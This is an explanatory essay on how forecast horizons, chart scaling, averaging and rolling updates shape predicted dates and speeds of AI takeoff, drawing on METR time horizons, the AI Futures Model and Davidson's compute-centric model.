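# How forecast horizon and rolling updates shape predicted dates of AI takeoff

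## What is being forecast when someone dates an AI takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human ability. The idea is that AI systems that can do AI research help build better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Nobody knows how strong this feedback loop will be or when it will start. Forecasters mostly estimate the date by extending a trend in what AI can do. When new models come out, they extend the trend again from the new data, and the predicted date moves.

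Many of the best-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Its members publish a mathematical model of AI progress along with their own judgements, and they revise both every few months.

"Takeoff in 2030" could be a claim about when some milestone arrives, how long the takeoff lasts after that, or how fast AI is progressing at a given moment. People often confuse these, though a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2032. Lifland separately estimated how long the takeoff would last, giving a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of that milestone and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years.

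Steepness is different again, because it describes a pace. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They needed several further models to derive a date from that figure.

A single change in pace can shift both the date and the duration. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* had a takeoff running over the course of 2027. When Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events, they found measurable progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. So it would start later, and it would also take about a year and a half where the scenario had it taking one. (By July 2026 they thought 75% was nearer the mark.)

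### The milestones

The date also depends heavily on which event the forecaster has in mind. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, describes a 2023 survey of published AI researchers. Their median answer was 2047 for AI that does every task better or more cheaply than humans, but 2116 for the automation of all occupations. As 80,000 Hours points out, occupations are just bundles of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date is 69 years later.

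Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project avoids forecasting "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost everything, and mainly uses narrower milestones:

- An Automated Coder (AC) can do all of an AI company's coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
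- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of the company's AI research. That includes choosing research directions and learning from experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. At this point the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The exact version imagines dropping the system into the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It qualifies if it could then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.
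- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is further above the best humans than the best humans are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The phrase about the present day ties the test to today's jobs, so the bar does not rise as the economy adapts to better AI. Even so, the thresholds are points someone chose on a continuous scale, and nothing dramatic has to happen when a system crosses one.

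Small changes in the thresholds matter when comparing forecasts. The group's April 2025 forecasts, published with *AI 2027*, were for a "superhuman coder", which had a stricter efficiency requirement than the AC. It had to match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, each working 30 times faster and each with 30 copies. By December 2025 the group had made the AC its main coding milestone, so the April and December dates are for different events. The choice of threshold also affects durations, since on any given curve a takeoff measured from AC to ASI will be longer than one measured from SAR to ASI.

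### Forecast origin and forecast horizon

Suppose a couple plan to marry on 20 June and start checking the weather forecast on 10 June. The forecast origin is the date on which someone makes a forecast, using the data available then. Here it is 10 June. The forecast horizon is the time from the origin to the event, which is ten days. When the couple check again the next morning, the origin is 11 June and the horizon is nine days. Each new check is a rolling update. The series is a fixed-event forecast because the event's date stays the same while the horizon shrinks.

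Their photographer also checks the weather, but only ever to decide whether to pack an umbrella for tomorrow. That is a fixed-horizon forecast, because it always looks one day ahead.

If the couple's forecast changes from sun to rain between the 10th and the 15th, new data may be the cause, but part of the change could also come from the shorter distance. A ten-day forecast may rely more on typical June weather than a five-day one does. In the photographer's series the distance never changes, so it cannot explain a change in the forecast.

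Forecasts of when AI will automate coding are fixed-event forecasts, but the date of the event is unknown. Someone forecasting the weather for a wedding knows the date and therefore the forecast horizon, while someone forecasting takeoff has to estimate both. A forecaster who answers "2030" in 2025 and "2031" in 2026 has moved the date by a year and kept a horizon of five years. If they answer "2030" both times, the date stays the same and the horizon shrinks to four years.

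### Median and mode

Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years, and then they or a journalist pick one date to summarize the forecast. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the single most likely date. The two are the same if the distribution is symmetrical with one peak, but forecasts of AI milestones tend to be lopsided, because the event cannot happen in the past and might happen very late. In December 2025, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, so his median was five years after his 10% date but more than fifty years before his 90% date.

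The mode and median of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and 10% in 2030, with the other 43% spread over later years. The mode is 2027. The cumulative probability is 47% at the end of 2029 and 57% at the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030. Both dates summarize the same forecast, in which there is an 80% chance that the milestone does not arrive in 2027.

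*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander had already said so when the scenario came out. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he suggested reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

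*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that when AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later compared the old mode, 2027, with newer medians or model outputs and reported a delay. One year of that delay for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland already existed at publication, so that part did not reflect a change of mind. The group concedes that it had not given its old medians much prominence. Some ambiguity remains. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his coauthors had tried to write down what was most likely, and that one could debate whether for dates this means the median or the mode.

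Forecast dates can also differ because a model's output may not match its author's considered opinion. AI Futures Project reports the two separately. Lifland's version of the December 2025 model had a median of late 2030 for AC. He pushed that back to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

### What a METR time horizon measures

Many of these forecasts start from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The METR time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI on each task several times and fits a curve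 for the chance of success against task length. In its simplest form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length for a human, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the METR time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long. METR also publishes an 80% version, which is always shorter than the 50% one.

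An AI with a two-hour METR time horizon is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it can do, so the horizon is not the length of time it works alone. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a METR time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

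The measurements are also rough. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. METR was still updating its capability measurements in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities were getting harder to measure.

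Despite the similar names, a METR time horizon measures how hard a task an AI can do, while a forecast horizon is the time between a forecast and the date it concerns. On 14 January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest METR time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. The median guess was 24 hours, and the forecast horizon was eleven and a half months. By 5 March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the best model in January, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the software forecasts much too conservative. As AI improves, METR time horizons will usually get longer while the forecast horizon to takeoff gets shorter.

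### Exponential growth, superexponential growth and "discontinuity"

A quantity grows exponentially if its doubling time stays the same, and superexponentially if its doubling time gets shorter. The table shows two hypothetical trends that both start at a METR time horizon of one hour and take six months to double the first time. After that, the exponential trend keeps doubling every six months, while each superexponential doubling takes 20% less time than the one before.

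| Doublings so far | METR time horizon | Months elapsed, exponential | Months elapsed, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 6 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 12 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 18 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 32 hours | 30 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 60 | 26.8 |
| 20 | about 1 million hours | 120 | 29.7 |

After two doublings the trends are little more than a month apart, a gap that would be hard to detect with measurements as rough as METR's. After ten they are almost three years apart. The superexponential doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into 30 months, at which point the formula has no finite value. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. The model breaks down there, but no physical quantity becomes infinite.

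The AI Futures Project nevertheless argues for using such curves. If some future AI outperforms humans at tasks of every length, no finite METR time horizon describes it, so the trend must reach infinity at a finite date. METR calls this a good argument but says there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, one of the curves that reach infinity.

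In debates about takeoff, "discontinuity" usually means either a very fast stretch of growth or the point where a fitted curve reaches infinity, neither of which is a literal jump. The last ten superexponential doublings in the table all happen within three months, so someone who looked only once a quarter would think progress had jumped, though the curve is smooth throughout. In the AI Futures Project's model, progress levels off at the limits of intelligence rather than reaching infinity. Kokotajlo does consider a real break in the trend, a "discontinuous phase shift", as an alternative to the smooth curve. But a forecaster would not know when the break was coming, so the probability that it had already happened should still rise fairly smoothly with time.

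A predicted takeoff date therefore raises three questions. Does the length of the forecast horizon by itself change how steep the takeoff appears? How does the date move when forecasters refit the curve to newer data? How can they correct for either effect?

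## Why does the same growth curve look steeper when it is drawn further ahead?

A longer forecast horizon can make growth look steeper even if the growth rate never rises, because people usually scale a chart so that the curve just fills it. Suppose two charts of the same size show the same trend, one projected five years ahead and the other ten. The ten-year chart fits twice as many years into the same width and far more growth into the same height, so the early years look nearly flat and the last few look steep.

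The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let a quantity grow exponentially at rate g, so that after t years it is e^(gt) times its starting value. Draw it on a chart that covers H years, with a vertical axis running from zero to the final value. If x is the fraction of the way across the chart, then the curve's height, as a fraction of the chart's height, is

height = e^(gH(x − 1))

The slope at any point is gH times the height. The height at the right edge is 1, so the slope there is gH. Doubling the horizon H doubles that slope, even though the growth rate g stays the same.

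For a quantity that doubles every year, g is about 0.69. The table shows how this trend looks on square charts that cover three different time spans.

| Length of chart | Total growth | Slope at right edge | Angle at right edge | Share of the rise in the last year | Where the curve reaches 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 32-fold | 3.5 | 74° | 52% | year 3.2 |
| 10 years | 1,024-fold | 6.9 | 82° | 50% | year 7.2 |
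| 20 years | about 1 million-fold | 13.9 | 86° | 50% | year 16.2 |

On the five-year chart, the quantity rises by 31 units, from 1 to 32, and 16 of them come in the final year. On the ten-year chart, it rises by 1,023 units, from 1 to 1,024, and 512 of them come in the final year. About half the rise comes in the final year on both charts, but that year takes up a fifth of the five-year chart's width and only a tenth of the ten-year chart's.

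### The supposed knee

Many people see a bend in an exponential curve, where slow growth seems to give way to fast growth. *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data* (Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas, 2024) notes that the early part of an exponential tends to look slow and the middle roughly quadratic, so only the late part looks exponential. The futurist Ray Kurzweil calls the bend "the knee in the curve", according to Knowledge (XXG)'s encyclopedia entry on his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*.

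An exponential has no knee of its own, because starting the chart a year later multiplies every value by the same factor, and the curve looks identical once the vertical axis is rescaled. If the knee is the point where the curve's slope reaches 45 degrees, it falls in year 3.2 on the five-year chart and year 7.2 on the ten-year chart. In year 3.2 of the ten-year chart, the curve has reached less than 1% of its final height. A takeoff date read from the knee therefore depends on the length of the chart.

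*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) makes the same point by magnifying the chart. It takes a hyperbola, which grows faster than any exponential, and enlarges the stretch where the curve seems to explode. The change from slow to fast growth is gradual in the enlargement, and the paper concludes that any date for it would be "strongly subjective".

An S-curve does have a special point. It starts out almost exponential and then levels off, and its midpoint stays at the same date however long the chart is. (The curve still looks steeper on a longer chart, because its slope at the midpoint is gH/4 when the plateau fills the height.) *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks Kurzweil fits exponentials to trends that are really S-curves. Kurzweil replies that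 they disagree only about when the curves will level off. Early data rarely settle this, because the two shapes are nearly the same until growth starts to slow. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Twenty years later the American figure was about 92% and still rising.

### Kelly's objection to Kurzweil

Kurzweil's book predicts a "singularity", a profound transformation of human capability, in 2045. One of its charts, "Countdown to Singularity", plots major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The points lie close to a straight line. Inventions were several thousand years apart 10,000 years ago, but only a few decades apart a century ago.

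The chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to 2005 and found that it implied world-changing inventions should be about a week apart by then.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly developed the objection in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. This is because the horizontal axis counts back from the year the chart is drawn. If the gap between events is always a fifth of the time before the present, it is 200 years for events a thousand years ago, two years for events a decade ago, about ten weeks for events a year ago, and zero today. Moving "today" from 2005 to 1800 hardly changes the position of anything that happened a million years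 ago, so most of the line would look the same.

Kelly overstates the case in claiming that any graph on two logarithmic axes shows a singularity at the present. If the gaps between major inventions had always been 200 years, the line would be flat and would never reach zero. Franklin could also have checked whether major inventions were arriving every few weeks in 1800, as Drum in effect did for 2005.

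Ordinary charts have a similar problem, which Kelly illustrates with drawings by Philip Winston. Winston drew a curve that looks vertical after 30 years, then redrew it twice, adding ten years each time. In each new drawing, the part that had looked vertical now looked flat. If the curve doubled every year, ten extra years would shrink the old curve to about a thousandth of the chart's height.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that nobody should extend a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis. He had drawn the countdown chart only to show that change had sped up in the past. He thought a forecaster could extend a straight line if the time axis was linear and only the quantity axis was logarithmic, but only after checking that nothing would stop the growth.

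He also denied that "singularity" meant a point of infinite growth. He was concerned with the level that a smooth curve reaches. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, also in three doublings, and that changed the world.

I think this defence works, but it means that the bend in the curve plays no part in setting the date.

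The predicted date depends on a threshold that the forecaster has to justify separately. For example, the trend in METR time horizons gives a date for automated coding only once the forecaster decides how long a task AI must be able to do. If the time horizon doubles every six months, it will reach 1,000 times its present length in about five years, however the chart is drawn.

### How well people read these charts

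Experiments suggest that people are bad at correcting for chart scaling by eye, which makes the scaling matter more. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series of the form e^(bx) by intuition. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, the answers fitted αe^(βbx), with α at or slightly above 1 and β typically below 0.2. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, people expect fourfold growth when the quantity will actually grow 1,024-fold. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) criticises this classic research as flawed, but newer experiments have also found that people guess too low.

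Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of scale directly in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of five imaginary epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. Average growth was between 31% and 38% a day, and the right answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. Each volunteer saw every epidemic on four charts, whose vertical axes were linear or logarithmic and went up to 1,000 or 10,000. For the three fastest epidemics, the guesses were generally lowest on the linear chart that went up to 10,000, where the data filled only the bottom tenth. The axis range made no difference on the logarithmic charts.

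The experiment changed the chart's height rather than the number of years it covered, but extending a chart further ahead squashes the existing data in much the same way. A long linear chart can therefore make growth look explosive at the far end and flat in the recent data, and anyone extrapolating from the recent data by eye will probably guess too low.

Logarithmic charts help because they turn an exponential into a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines precisely and with little bias. But it is harder to read values off a logarithmic chart. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, gave 95 students either a linear or a logarithmic chart of imaginary Covid-19 cases in three countries. With the logarithmic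 chart, 96% correctly said which of two countries' paths the third would follow, compared with 60% with the linear one. But only 42% read off a value correctly with the logarithmic chart, compared with 86% with the linear one.

Better predictions may not change anyone's opinion, either. In April 2020, researchers showed a linear or logarithmic chart of Canada's Covid-19 cases to some of a sample of 2,500 Canadians. The choice of chart did not affect support for confinement (*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*).

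### Averaging makes a distant takeoff look gentle

The charts so far show a single path. Forecasters often publish an average over many possible paths instead, and that average looks flatter the further ahead they draw it.

Suppose a forecaster is sure that AI research will become fully automated overnight, but thinks this is equally likely to happen in any of the ten years from 2031 to 2040. Averaged over these possible futures, automation rises by ten percentage points a year for a decade, even though it jumps overnight in each of them.

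If the date has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, the averaged curve is steepest at the central date, where its slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. If σ is ten years, the slope peaks at 0.04 a year, and the curve takes about 26 years to climb from 10% to 90%. If σ is one year, the slope peaks at 0.4 a year, and the climb takes about two and a half years.

Forecasters usually know more about the date of an event as it gets closer. If they do, each rolling update will show a steeper averaged takeoff than the last, even though none of the individual paths has changed. Someone who compared only the published curves might conclude that the forecasters now expected a faster takeoff.

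The averaged curve also hides how long a takeoff lasts. If the overnight jump is replaced with a smooth rise that takes about five years to go from 10% to 90%, the peak slope falls only from 0.040 to 0.039 when there is ten years' uncertainty about the date. With one year's uncertainty, it falls visibly, from 0.40 to 0.18. These figures assume that the duration does not depend on the date. To show how fast they expect a takeoff to be, forecasters should therefore plot some individual paths, or line the paths up by the start of takeoff before averaging them.

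Psychologists call a similar problem the averaging effect. *On the difficulty to think in ratios* cites studies in which a power law fitted people's averaged judgements of magnitude but not the judgements of individuals.

Averaging can steepen a forecast as well as flatten it. If a quantity has no upper limit and its growth rate is uncertain, the average's growth rate can rise over time even though no single path's does. Take two equally likely paths, one doubling every year and the other every two years. In the first year their average grows by 71%, a doubling time of about 16 months. By the tenth year the faster path makes up most of the average, which is then doubling in little more than 12 months. Averaging the logarithms instead gives a constant doubling time of 16 months.

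### Measures that do not depend on the chart

The growth rate g and the doubling time, which is 0.69 divided by g, are the same however far ahead someone draws the curve. Doubling times are also easier to reason about. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) told 227 students that a country had 974 cases of a disease and asked how many it would have in 30 days. They told some students that cases were growing by 26% a day and others that cases were doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The right answer was about a million. The median guess was 15,000 among students given the growth rate and 256,000 among those given the doubling time.

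A forecaster can tell whether the growth rate is really rising by checking whether doubling times are shrinking. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary time axis, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and shrinking doubling times bend it upwards. For example, the human population doubled roughly every 1,900 years from 10,000 to 3000 BCE. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) calculates that if that rate had continued, there would be about 0.2 billion people today. There are about 8 billion, so the growth rate must have risen, and this conclusion doesn't depend on how the data are plotted.

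Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near therefore applies to steady exponential growth, but not to growth that is itself accelerating. Accelerating growth need not reach infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of doubly exponential growth, in which doubling times keep shrinking but the curve stays finite at every date. Kurzweil thought this more plausible than a curve that reaches infinity.

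Doubling times depend on what the forecaster measures, and Ord points out that it is unclear what a model of AI self-improvement should measure. If one score is the square of another, it doubles in half the time. A constant doubling time stays constant after squaring, but a more drastic change of scale, such as taking logarithms, can change whether growth looks exponential.

METR's measurements are also noisy enough that a few slightly early or late model releases could make doubling times appear to shrink by chance.

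## Is a later takeoff predicted to be a faster one?

Chart scaling and averaging only change how fast a takeoff looks, but a takeoff that starts in 2040 might actually be faster or slower than one that starts in 2028. The world would have more computers by then, which could speed up a takeoff, but whatever delayed it might also slow it down. In the two models that treat this in most detail, later takeoffs tend to be slower, though the effect depends on what caused the delay.

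Whether older forecasts predicted faster takeoffs than recent ones do is a separate question, and there is little evidence on it. Forecasters in 2020 and 2026 could agree on how the speed of takeoff depends on its date and still predict different durations, because they had different data and models.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model simulates research at a leading AI company in three stages. All three use the same equations, but different factors limit progress in each.

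The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). The model extends the trend in METR time horizons to estimate how much "effective compute" an AC would need. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for software improvements, so it doubles if a new algorithm gets the same result from half as many calculations.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The company can now write code for experiments very quickly but has a limited number of computers to run them on, so its choice of experiments matters more. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when the AC arrives, or if its taste improves quickly.

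The third stage is self-improvement by these AI researchers, up to the limits of intelligence. In some simulations, AI goes from SAR to superintelligence (ASI) within months. In others, self-improvement stalls and the company has to wait for more computing power.

The speed of takeoff depends heavily on whether each improvement comes faster than the last. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* measures this with a ratio, b. Suppose AI makes software research twice as fast as it would be with humans alone, then four times as fast, then eight. The ratio b is the time each doubling takes divided by the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes six months and b is 0.7, the second takes 4.2 months, and ten doublings take about 19 months. If b is 1.2, the second takes 7.2 months, and ten take 13 years.

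To define b, the group ignores the limits of intelligence and holds computing power and coding ability fixed, so that only research taste improves. Let S be the efficiency of the software. Its growth rate is

growth rate of S = (research taste × rate of experiments) / S^β

where β describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. With computing power fixed, taste is proportional to S^m, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β). Taste doubles once for every 1/m doublings of S, which gives

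b = 2^(β/m − 1)

If m is larger than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and b is below 1. With Eli Lifland's median parameters, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is about 1.2. In this model, b cannot fall below 0.5, even if ideas get no harder to find.

The model behind *AI 2027* had a b of about 0.7. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reported that b was below 1 in 38% of the new simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The two models are not directly comparable, because the old one assumed that computing power would stop growing during takeoff, while in the new one the company keeps adding computers. This makes takeoff faster for any given b, so takeoff need not stall at a b of 1.2. A reader who summarized the new model after talking to its developers put the median time from AC to ASI at five years.

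### Why early arrival goes with fast takeoff

Of the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b below the old model's value, about twice the share among all simulations. The group gives two reasons. Some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the coding milestone, so they bring the milestone forward and shorten the takeoff that follows. The group also built in a positive correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly its research taste improves.

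The second reason is an assumption the developers put in by hand. It seems sensible, since the same advances would probably help with both skills, but the simulations provide no independent evidence for it.

Neither reason implies that delay itself slows a takeoff. An early AC would be evidence that AI research is easy to automate, and therefore that takeoff will be fast. Similarly, a runner who reaches halfway early will probably run the second half fast too, but starting a minute late would not slow the runner's second half.

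In the model, a later start can itself make takeoff slower. A reader found that raising one setting from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the time from AC to ASI from 2.7 years to more than four. The setting controls how much easier or harder each doubling of the METR time horizon gets, and it is supposed to matter only before AC. One of the developers guessed that the change lengthened takeoff by delaying its start. Computing power grows more slowly in the model's later years, as companies run into limits on chips, energy and investment, so a later takeoff gets a smaller boost from new computers.

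The developer tested this by delaying AC in two ways. Changing the same setting to 0.99 put AC in January 2040 and ASI in March 2044. Lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months put AC in December 2039 and ASI in February 2044. Both takeoffs lasted four years and two months, as expected if the start date determines takeoff length. The developer added that the settings might also affect takeoff by making coding automation more gradual. The developer thought slower growth in computing power probably had the larger effect, but that confirming this would take more work.

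Forecasters disagree widely about that setting. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which proposes a model with 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, objects that the setting could move AC from 2028 to 2049. So two people who agree about everything after AC could still predict quite different takeoffs just because they extend a benchmark trend differently.

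### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson had found a similar pattern in a model he built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and released in 2023. He measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that businesses could profitably switch to AI within a year if they made it a priority.

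The basic calculation is distance divided by speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every task than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten, but he finds anything from one to eight factors plausible. His evidence is indirect, such as comparisons between successive language models and between human and chimpanzee brains.

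If only human investment drove progress, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and crossing the gap would take about eight years. Davidson's full model includes more bottlenecks, which raise the estimate to about 12 years, and AI doing some of the research, which cuts it to about five.

In a standard economic model, if AI does a fraction x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Output can rise further if AI does much more of its own tasks, but the human tasks limit this extra gain. Under Davidson's best guess for how severe this bottleneck is, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks therefore speeds up research by a factor of 2 to 8, at least at first, and automating three quarters speeds it up by a factor of 4 to 64.

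These figures come from single best guesses. When Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with varying parameters, the median takeoff was about three years. A tenth of the simulated takeoffs were shorter than 0.8 years and a tenth were longer than 12.5. The median fell from five years to three partly because he redrew the parameters of any simulation that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which left smaller gaps on average. He also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

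The commonly quoted figure of three years depends on the start and end points chosen. Davidson admits that starting when AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because a single success such as self-driving cars might account for it, and 50% too high because AI might already be transforming the economy by then. The median rises to 4.3 years if only tasks in AI software and hardware research are counted. This is because in some simulations AI is already doing most AI research by the time it can do 20% of the economy's tasks, and the rest of the economy then follows quickly.

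Measuring from full automation gives a much shorter takeoff. Davidson expected AI to take less than a year to go from matching human professionals at every cognitive task to far surpassing them. Astral Codex Ten quotes the estimate as 1 to 12 months. Measuring takeoff as the time it takes economic growth to rise from 5% to 30% a year might give a longer duration than any of these, because businesses could be slow to adopt the technology.

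Davidson also ran the simulations with a much lower estimate of the computing power needed to train AGI. The table gives each requirement as the number of calculations training would take with 2020 algorithms.

| | Median requirement about 10³⁶ | Median requirement about 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Median year AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2033 |
| Median takeoff, whole economy | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
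| Median takeoff, AI research tasks | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 90th percentile takeoff, whole economy | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

With the lower requirement, full automation comes ten years sooner and the median takeoff is more than a year shorter. One reason is that the gap between 20% and 100% automation cannot be wider than the gap between today's AI and AGI, so it must be small if AGI is close. The other is that companies can cross part of the gap quickly by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. If AGI is easy to develop, that share will still be small when takeoff begins, so companies can still increase it a lot.

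The relationship reverses if the difficulty of AGI stays the same. Suppose that training AGI takes 10³⁶ calculations, but nobody knows how many it takes to automate the first 20% of tasks. If it takes far fewer, useful AI arrives early and speeds up research for years, so AGI comes sooner even though takeoff is longer. If it takes nearly as many, AI gives little help until late, which delays AGI and makes takeoff short.

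A later AGI goes with a slower takeoff if the delay comes from AGI being harder to build, and with a faster one if it comes from weaker AI being less useful than people had hoped. We therefore can't infer takeoff speed from a date such as 2040 unless the forecaster explains why they expect AGI then rather than in 2030.

### The argument from stored compute

Daniel Kokotajlo doubts his own group's result for a different reason. In December 2025 he suggested that a later takeoff might be extremely fast because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. He also thought the first methods to reach the threshold would be wasteful, which would presumably leave large efficiency gains for AI researchers to find. He was unsure of this and said he wanted to think about it more.

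Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In an example from Davidson, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, a company trains AGI over four months with 10³² calculations, then uses a tenth of the same computers to run copies as software researchers. If each copy needs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, the company can run about 100 million of them. Davidson guesses that doubling the quality of AI software would by then take about 4 million researcher-years. The copies could do that in about a month (simple division gives two weeks).

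If training AGI had taken only 10²⁸ calculations, and each copy needed the same compute to run, the company would have 10,000 copies, half as many as the 20,000 human researchers Davidson assumes in the example. He therefore warned that if AGI takes very little compute to train, there may be too few copies to speed up research much. This is Kokotajlo's argument in reverse, with an early arrival leading to a slower takeoff.

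Whether a later takeoff would be faster probably depends on why AGI is late. If AGI is late because it needs enormous amounts of computing power, much of the world's stock of computers will not be spare when it arrives, and companies will have used up many of the easier ideas along the way. If it is late because nobody has had some crucial idea, computers could accumulate for years and all become useful at once.

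Neither model is a good test of the second case. In the developer's two tests of the AI Futures Model, AC came later because it required more effective compute. Davidson's model assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, so progress never depends on finding a new kind of algorithm. I think Kokotajlo's argument is plausible for a delay caused by a missing algorithm, but nobody has shown how likely such a delay is.

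### Did older forecasts predict faster takeoffs?

The AI Futures Project has revised its modelled takeoff several times, which gives a short series of forecasts from different origins. Between April and December 2025 the median takeoff became slower, and the new model gave only a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median. (It is a coincidence that 38% is also the share of simulations with b below 1.)

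The main reason was a new method for estimating how strongly AI improves itself. The old model's key parameter came from a single guess about how long humans alone would take to get from a superhuman coder to a SAR. For the new model, the group looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on various measures, and concluded that research taste would improve more slowly than the old model implied. Very slow takeoffs also became less likely, because computing power keeps growing in the new model.

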